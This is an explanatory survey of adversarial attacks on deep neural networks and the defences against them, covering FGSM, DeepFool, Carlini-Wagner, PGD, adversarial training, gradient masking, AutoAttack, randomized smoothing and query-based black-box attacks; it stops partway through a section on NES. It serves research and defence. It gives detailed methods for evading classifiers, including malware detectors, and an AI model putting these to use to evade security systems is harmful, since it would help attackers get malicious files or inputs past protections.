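# Adversarial attacks on deep neural networks: the research field since 2017 and its place in trustworthy AI

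## What is an adversarial attack on a neural network?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, intended to make the model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes the colour of each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. The network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Outside vision, an attacker can add harmless material to a malicious file until a malware detector lets it through, or alter a recording so that a speech-recognition system transcribes words that no listener hears.

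Research on adversarial attacks began with spam filters in the 2000s. It became a large field after 2013, when researchers found that deep neural networks were vulnerable too, and it grew fast from about 2017. Researchers increasingly describe it as work on trustworthy AI, which raises the question of how closely the field follows concerns about safety.

### From pixels to labels

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, contains pictures in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

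An image classifier is a function that takes this list of numbers, x, and returns a score for each class. Its label for the image, C(x), is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores by passing the numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The multipliers in those layers are the network's weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score.

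Training relies on the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation works for the input, and it is useful to an attacker because it shows, for each of the 3,072 pixel values, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make the model get it wrong, usually through a change that a person would ignore. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two usual goals using the true label y and the model's prediction C(x') for the altered image x'. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x') ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x') = y*, where y* is a label the attacker chooses. For an image of a ship, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than "ship", while a targeted attack might require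 the label "frog". Targeted attacks are generally harder.

### How large a change counts

Without some limit the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the photograph of a ship with a photograph of a frog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the change with a norm, a rule for turning 3,072 separate changes into one number. Two norms dominate:

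- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets every value in the picture move by up to eight of its 255 steps.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.

The two norms allow different kinds of change. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2.3/255, but the attacker could also use the whole budget to change a single value by half its range. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), attacks under either norm tend in practice to alter all the pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur at most.

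*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) spells out the assumption behind the budget, which is that a change this small does not alter what the picture shows, so the right answer stays the same. This assumption works reasonably well for photographs but badly for malware, where closeness to the original file hardly matters and the altered program must still do its damage.

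### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The attacker's goal and budget are two parts of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues insist on specifying one because a claim that a network is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false if it doesn't specify an attacker.

The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most query it, receiving one output for each input. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also describes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker might know the network's architecture but not its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a "no-box" setting,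 in which the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Yet researchers mostly test defences with white-box attacks, partly because these are the strongest and so measure a defence's robustness most accurately. Researchers also follow a principle from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails as soon as the secret leaks. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but the reverse does not hold.

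Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, this would count only the images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For most networks nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack may find more errors. A robust accuracy figure means very little unless it is reported with the attack, norm and ε used.

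### The discoveries of 2013

Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. Those filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most against the message and add a few that counted in its favour, while keeping the text readable.

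An early test of a nonlinear classifier used an attack designed, in effect, for linear models, and for a while nonlinear classifiers seemed as if they might be safer. In that test, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) reported that their most aggressive attack on a detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025 percent of the files. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tried an attack that suits nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which they had first presented at a conference in 2013. Their detector computed a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file, the attack follows the gradient of g downhill in small steps. Whenever a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attack pulls the file back to the limit.

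The detectors counted keywords in a PDF's internal structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. A nonlinear version was somewhat more robust. Small neural networks with one hidden layer appeared much more robust still, partly because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left the attack without a useful gradient. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

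They also tried the attack without access to the detector's internals. They trained a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls, on 100 files labelled by the target detector, and attacked the surrogate instead. In the version without the extra term, the success rate fell only slightly.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to deep networks the same year with a different purpose. As Biggio and Roli tell it, they wanted to see what a network had learned to look for in an image. They searched for the smallest change that would turn one label into another, and expected to see the object or its background visibly altered. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the search as a minimisation over x':

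c·‖x − x'‖₂² + L(x', t), with every value of x' between 0 and 1.

The first term is the squared L2 distance between the new image and the original, which keeps the two close. The second is the loss for the attacker's target label t, which is small when the network classifies the image as t. The constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues ran a standard gradient-based optimiser with different values of c and kept the closest image that the network still misclassified.

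Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", found that almost invisible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled photographs of quite different things "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could not see. A network trained on handwritten digits classified 0 percent of the adversarial examples made for it correctly, but 51 percent of digits under heavy random noise, so the size of the change did not explain the errors. Linear classifiers had the same weakness, which was a clue to the cause.

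### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Early explanations had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. The paper's argument starts with a model that has no layers.

Take a linear classifier with the score s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b. A positive score means "ship" and a negative one "not a ship". If the attacker adds a change η to the image, the score moves by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Under an L∞ budget each ηᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others, so the attacker can choose the best value for each one separately. To push the score down as far as possible, lower the pixel value by ε wherever its weight is positive and raise it by ε wherever its weight is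 negative. In symbols, η = −ε·sign(w). Every pixel value then takes ε·|wᵢ| off the score. If m is the average absolute weight, the total drop is

ε · m · n.

For example, if the image has n = 3,072 values, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), then changing each value lowers the score by only about 0.0003 on average. Together, the changes lower it by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. An image that scored 0.5, and so was classified as a ship, now scores −0.46. This assumes that no value is too close to black or white to change by the full ε. Changing each value by 5/255 would have been enough to make the score negative.

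Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the attacker picks the signs at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This largely explains why a network can cope with heavy noise and still fail on a faint pattern. The number of inputs also matters, because the limit on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, while the sum over pixels grows unless the weights shrink to match.

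A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance any smooth function is nearly so. Close to x, the loss changes by approximately the gradient ∇L multiplied by η, value by value, and added up. The gradient has taken the place of the weights. The attacker wants the loss to go up this time, so the sign is positive:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation and one step, where Szegedy and colleagues had needed a whole search.

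For a truly linear model, the step is the best possible one under the L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A change of a quarter of the range from black to white is visible, but people can still read the digits. Neural networks of the kind they tested next normally classify about 99 percent of digits correctly. At the same ε, the network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, so its robust accuracy under this attack was 10.6 percent. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 percent. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as those networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of the adversarial examples. On a full-sized photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label.

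Such a crude step works so often that it is good evidence, though not proof, that networks behave in a roughly linear way around ordinary images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, whereas the linear explanation assumes a single one. Researchers have since proposed other causes. The method is also not a good test of a defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues meant it as a demonstration of linearity, and stronger white-box attacks take many small steps instead of one.

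All these attacks alter an input to a trained model, which NIST calls evasion. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. In a backdoor attack, the attacker usually plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

### Robustness, security and safety

Robustness, in its everyday sense, means that a system keeps working when conditions change. Adversarial robustness is correct behaviour on inputs an attacker chooses, while natural robustness is correct behaviour on inputs that differ from the training data unintentionally, for example because of fog or a hospital's new scanner. Testers usually measure natural robustness as an average over many cases and adversarial robustness by the worst case they can find. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system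 that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately. Their reasons for studying attacks include testing the worst case, stopping real attackers, and measuring how far machine perception still differs from human perception.

Security and safety are harder to define. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the traditional meanings in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Security protects a system from malicious outsiders, while safety protects the outside world from harm the system might do. By these definitions, a poisoned training set is a security problem, and a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety problem.

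Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent, with accidents falling under safety and deliberate attacks under security. They compare the two to ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals damage from a noisy line, but anyone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

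Many people use the words differently. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter, as Lin and colleagues note. But the US National Science Foundation ran a funding programme for safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

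## How did attacks and defences develop from 2013 onwards?

The fast gradient sign method showed that even a very simple attack could work. Over the next few years researchers built stronger attacks, partly to measure robustness properly and partly to test newly published defences. Most of those defences failed, but the main exception is adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. On CIFAR-10 it has raised robust accuracy from nearly zero for an ordinary network to at least 71 percent.

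### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that alters a label, since the size of that change is a natural measure of robustness. For a linear classifier the answer is exact. The images with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles:

r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w, which has length |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

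The ship classifier from the previous section has a score of 0.5 and 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01. Since ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, the boundary is 0.90 away in L2 distance, and the attacker reaches it by changing every input value by about 4/255. If the weights differ in size, DeepFool changes each value in proportion to its weight, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes them all by the same amount.

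Because a deep network's decision boundary is curved, DeepFool repeatedly replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image and moves the image to the nearest point where that approximation is zero, stopping when the label changes. It then increases the total change by 2 percent so that the image crosses the boundary rather than landing on it. With more than two classes, DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest boundary, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the network assigns.

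On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3 percent of the image's L2 norm, against 12 percent for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was built for the L∞ norm. Szegedy and colleagues' search found changes almost as small, at 2.4 percent, but took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one.

### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

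Papernot and colleagues had meanwhile proposed defensive distillation, which seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Both its apparent success and its failure involve the last step of a classifier, in which the softmax function turns the network's raw score for each class, called a logit, into a probability. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

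Defensive distillation trains a network with every logit divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network of the same architecture to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again at temperature T. The second network is then used with T set back to 1. Learning from probabilities, which carry more information than labels alone, was meant to reduce the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

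Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the good results came from numerical rounding. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. If an ordinary network gives two classes logits of 5 and 2, their probabilities are roughly 95 and 5 percent. The distilled network gives logits of 500 and 200, which makes the second probability about 10⁻¹³⁰. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The existing attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed. After shrinking the logits again and making two other minor changes to a standard attack, Carlini and Wagner could make the network classify 96.4 percent of handwritten digits as a digit of their choice.

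They followed this a month later with a general attack, which became one of the standard tests. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x') = max( max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x')ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x')ᵢ is the logit for class i, and t is the label the attacker wants. The terms do the following work:

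- ‖δ‖₂² keeps the change small, as in Szegedy and colleagues' search.
- f measures how far the target class trails the leading class. If "ship" has a logit of 9 and the target "frog" has 6, then f = 3. With κ = 0, f drops to zero once "frog" catches up, and from then on only the size of the change matters.
- κ sets how decisive the error must be. With κ = 5 the attack keeps pushing until "frog" leads by 5. Such confident errors are more likely to fool other models too.
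- c sets the balance. If it is too small, the image hardly moves and keeps its label. If it is too large, the first steps are greedy and the final change is bigger than it had to be. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack guarantees this by writing each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and then searching over w.

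The important difference from the 2013 search is that f uses logits, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used the training loss. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f, and the training loss performed worst. Its gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked for the whole search.

The attack succeeded on every image, for every target label, on both ordinary and distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, the average change towards the easiest target had an L2 size of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Distillation made the attack slightly harder, raising the average change towards a random target on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but that is still too small for a person to see. The attack usually ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

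### Projected gradient descent

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works. A defender who has promised robustness within a fixed budget has a different question, which is whether any change inside the budget works. The usual tool for that is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard, although Kurakin and colleagues had already run the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors had the same pattern of stepping and pulling back. The update is

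xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255, a pixel value that began at 120 on the 0–255 scale must stay between 112 and 128, and each step changes it by 2. If it has reached 127 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. Another value began at 60, has reached 57 and has a negative gradient. It moves to 55, which is within its range of 52 to 68, so the projection leaves it unchanged. After updating all 3,072 values, the attacker computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process.

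PGD is stronger than a single large step because it recomputes the gradient at each step, and the slope of the loss changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 56.1 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under twenty.

PGD could still get stuck at a poor solution. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different places, but the loss was nearly the same in every run. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find anything much worse for the network than PGD does. This has held up fairly well for their own network.

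### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that makes the loss on image x as large as possible, given a network with weights θ. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average (E) over images x and their labels y. Ordinary training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network.

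For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case images can also be used to solve the outer problem, minimising the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for real networks, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in the experiments.

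The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at the full budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images this method produces and had no robustness to PGD.

Trained with seven PGD steps per image, the CIFAR-10 network reached the 45.8 percent robust accuracy given above, at ε = 8/255. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory", but nobody had previously reported accuracy this high against such a broad set of attacks. The network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly, down from 95.2 percent for the same network trained normally.

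Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, as does each weight update. With seven steps per update, training against PGD needs eight passes where ordinary training needs one, so it takes roughly eight times as long. The network also has to be large, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. For example, a network trained under an L∞ budget can remain vulnerable to changes measured by another norm.

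### Why masked gradients mislead

Adversarial training required a lot of computation, and many researchers hoped for defences that needed less. Several appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted there that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence left the attacker without a useful gradient, much as distillation had. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's own paper had set for attackers.

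A masked gradient is misleading because the robust accuracy figure doesn't show why an attack failed. Either no adversarial example exists within the budget, or one exists and the attack couldn't find it.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. Because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues run the defence as designed to get the prediction, but compute the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

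Other defences resized or altered the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was of little use for the next. Attackers counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws. A third group of defences ran the image through a long chain of computation before classifying it, which made gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid computing gradients through the chain.

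Without any added adversarial training, four of the seven defences had 0 percent accuracy under attack, and two more had 5 and 9 percent. The seventh, which was only partly broken, kept 55 percent accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not obscure their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 percent accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no evidence against the claims made for it.

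Their paper also lists symptoms of a masked gradient: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100 percent of the time. Any of these means that attacks are failing because the gradient is masked, not because the model is robust.

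### Thirteen more defences

The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences that their creators tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them. Most proved no more robust than an undefended model. The defences were not chosen at random, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many published defences fail. But the team reported every defence they initially selected, and in all but one case the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

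The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of whether the attack had succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended at an image the network still classified correctly. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone would have produced.

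Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gives largely non-mathematical reasons for the pattern. Researchers who have spent six months on a defence have no incentive to break it, because a broken defence is not publishable. Each of the main conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defences, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to check them. Carlini was most worried that researchers proposing new defences knew about masked gradients and argued at length that their defences did not have them, but were wrong.

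### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If defenders can't be relied on to test their own defences well, one answer is not to let them choose the attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. An image counts as robust only if all four fail to make the model misclassify it.

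Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with a step of 2ε and check at intervals how many recent steps have raised the loss. If too few have, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far. One of the two also replaces the usual loss with a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits cannot make the gradient vanish as they did in distilled networks. The third attack, like DeepFool, looks for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradient, so it can help detect gradient masking.

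Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 percentage points lower in 13. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9 to 26.9 percent. A network with a "k-winners-take-all" design, also one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, fell from 52.4 to 18.5 percent. Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 20.4 percent, while none of the three gradient-based attacks brought it below 32 percent. Athalye and colleagues had described this symptom. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, falling from 47.0 to 44.0 percent.

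AutoAttack is in some tension with Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, though Croce and Hein don't really dispute that claim. They offer AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should pass, and a defender can still design a defence that withstands its four fixed attacks but fails against a fifth. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but treats adaptive attacks as complementary, since it aims to record the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

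The common test lets researchers track progress on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network classifies 44.0 percent of the images correctly. The best model in Croce and Hein's comparison, from 2019, reached 59.5 percent with additional training data. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a tracker that lists a few RobustBench results, gives 66.1 percent for a model from 2021 and 71.1 percent for one from 2023, so the current record is at least that high. Even at 71.1 percent, an attacker still defeats the network on nearly three images in ten. Gains over successive two-year periods were about 15, 7 and 5 points. Progress has slowed, but three intervals are too few to say where it will stop.

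### Randomized smoothing

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. By contrast, a certified defence proves that no change to a given image within some distance can alter its predicted label. Exact proofs become impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed as a certified defence, avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box and proving a property of its behaviour under noise.

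The method adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, asks the network for a label each time, and returns the most frequent one. σ is the typical size of the noise on each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent label under the noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority label cannot change for any alteration with an L2 size below

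R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. If "ship" gets 99 percent of the noisy votes and "frog" gets the rest, then with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), about 0.58. If "ship" gets only 90 percent, the radius falls to 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst possible network. Suppose there are two classes and the only thing known about the network is that "ship" wins a share p_A of the votes around the original image. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Of all the networks consistent with p_A, the one that loses the most "ship" votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of "ship" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.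 That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula above for two classes. Any real network with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the method estimates a cautious lower limit from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it needs far fewer copies.

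On ImageNet, 49 percent of test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5, compared with 12 percent at a radius of 3. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of each image, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 to 44 percent between those two settings.

These radii are small compared with the perturbations used in the attacks above. The L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. A certificate of 0.5 therefore covers only a small part of the perturbations AutoAttack may use. Even a large certificate might not give security against a real attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) argues that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness, and identifies adversarial training and smoothing as the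 defences that survive adaptive testing.

### Why the field took off around 2017

By 2017 the tools for working on adversarial examples were widely available. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, class the influential attacks published before 2018 as a "first generation" that supplied the core algorithms, which later work largely refined or applied to new tasks. A search used in 2013 took most of a minute per image. By 2017 there were alternatives that took a second or less, and PGD could be written in a few lines of code.

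Researchers also shared software. CleverHans is a free library of attacks, and its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes how to run DeepFool by creating an attack object and calling one function. Carlini and Wagner used the library's version of a rival attack in their comparisons. They also released their own code, as did Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited anyone to try to break them.

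It is well established that researchers used the attacks and the software. The claim that these tools drew people into the field is inferred from the timing, which is not very precise because the tools arrived one by one between 2014 and 2017. The evidence that the 2017 NIPS competition on attacks and defences drew people in is weaker still. The competition came at the right moment and gave newcomers a defined task, but the field was already growing, and a competition may attract people because its subject is already popular.

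The general growth of deep learning must explain a good part of the rise. Akhtar and colleagues date deep learning's rise in computer vision to 2012, and say its weaknesses came to matter because of uses such as driver assistance and face recognition on phones. More researchers working on neural networks would have meant more papers on adversarial examples even without better tools. If this were the whole explanation, papers on adversarial attacks would have stayed a constant share of all machine learning papers, which can be checked.

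The failures probably helped too, because a broken defence left the problem open and gave the next researcher a stronger attack to cite and a reason to try again. Many researchers were still trying in 2020, after two well-publicised rounds of failure. Carlini counted fifty to a hundred defences submitted per conference, though this count doesn't show why the researchers started.

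## How can an attacker succeed by only querying a model?

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need the network's gradient, which an attacker can't compute without the weights. A company that sells image recognition online keeps the weights private, but any customer can query the model, and an attacker who makes enough queries can find out which changes to a picture bring the model closer to a mistake.

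The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the model returns. A score-based attack uses the probability or score the model returns for each class. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label and usually needs more queries. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which takes few queries or none but works only if the examples also fool the target model.

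### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the gradient instead of computing it. To learn how the loss f responds to pixel value i, the attacker raises that value by a tiny amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Here eᵢ is zero everywhere except at value i, where it is 1, and h is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.0003 after the increase and 1.9997 after the decrease, the method of finite differences gives a slope of 0.0006/0.0002, or 3.

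ZOO otherwise follows the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack compares logits, which an online service doesn't return, so ZOO compares the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The result is the same, because the logarithms of softmax probabilities differ by the same amounts as the logits. If "ship" has a logit of 9 and "frog" a logit of 6, the logarithms of their probabilities also differ by 3.

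The drawback of this method is the number of queries it needs. At two queries per pixel value, estimating one full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. An attack of 1,000 steps on the photograph would take about 300 million queries.

ZOO therefore measures only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values and picks again. On photographs, it also searches for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of changes and enlarges it to the size of the picture, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust. For difficult images, it later switches to finer patterns and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

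Chen and colleagues tried this on 150 ImageNet photographs and Inception-v3, a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. With at most 384,000 queries per image, ZOO changed the label of 88.9 percent of the photographs. The changes had an average L2 size of 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack, which succeeded on every photograph. Targeted attacks needed many more queries. Getting the network to label one difficult photograph of a bagel as a "grand piano" took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) later cut ZOO's average query count by at least 93 percent.

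### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every pixel value at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, draws a random noise pattern u, adds a faint copy of it to the image and queries the model, then subtracts the same copy and queries again. If P is the probability of the label the attacker wants, the difference between the two answers shows whether moving along u raises or lowers P. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

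∇P ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · ( P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ),

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 25 patterns per step, for 50 queries.

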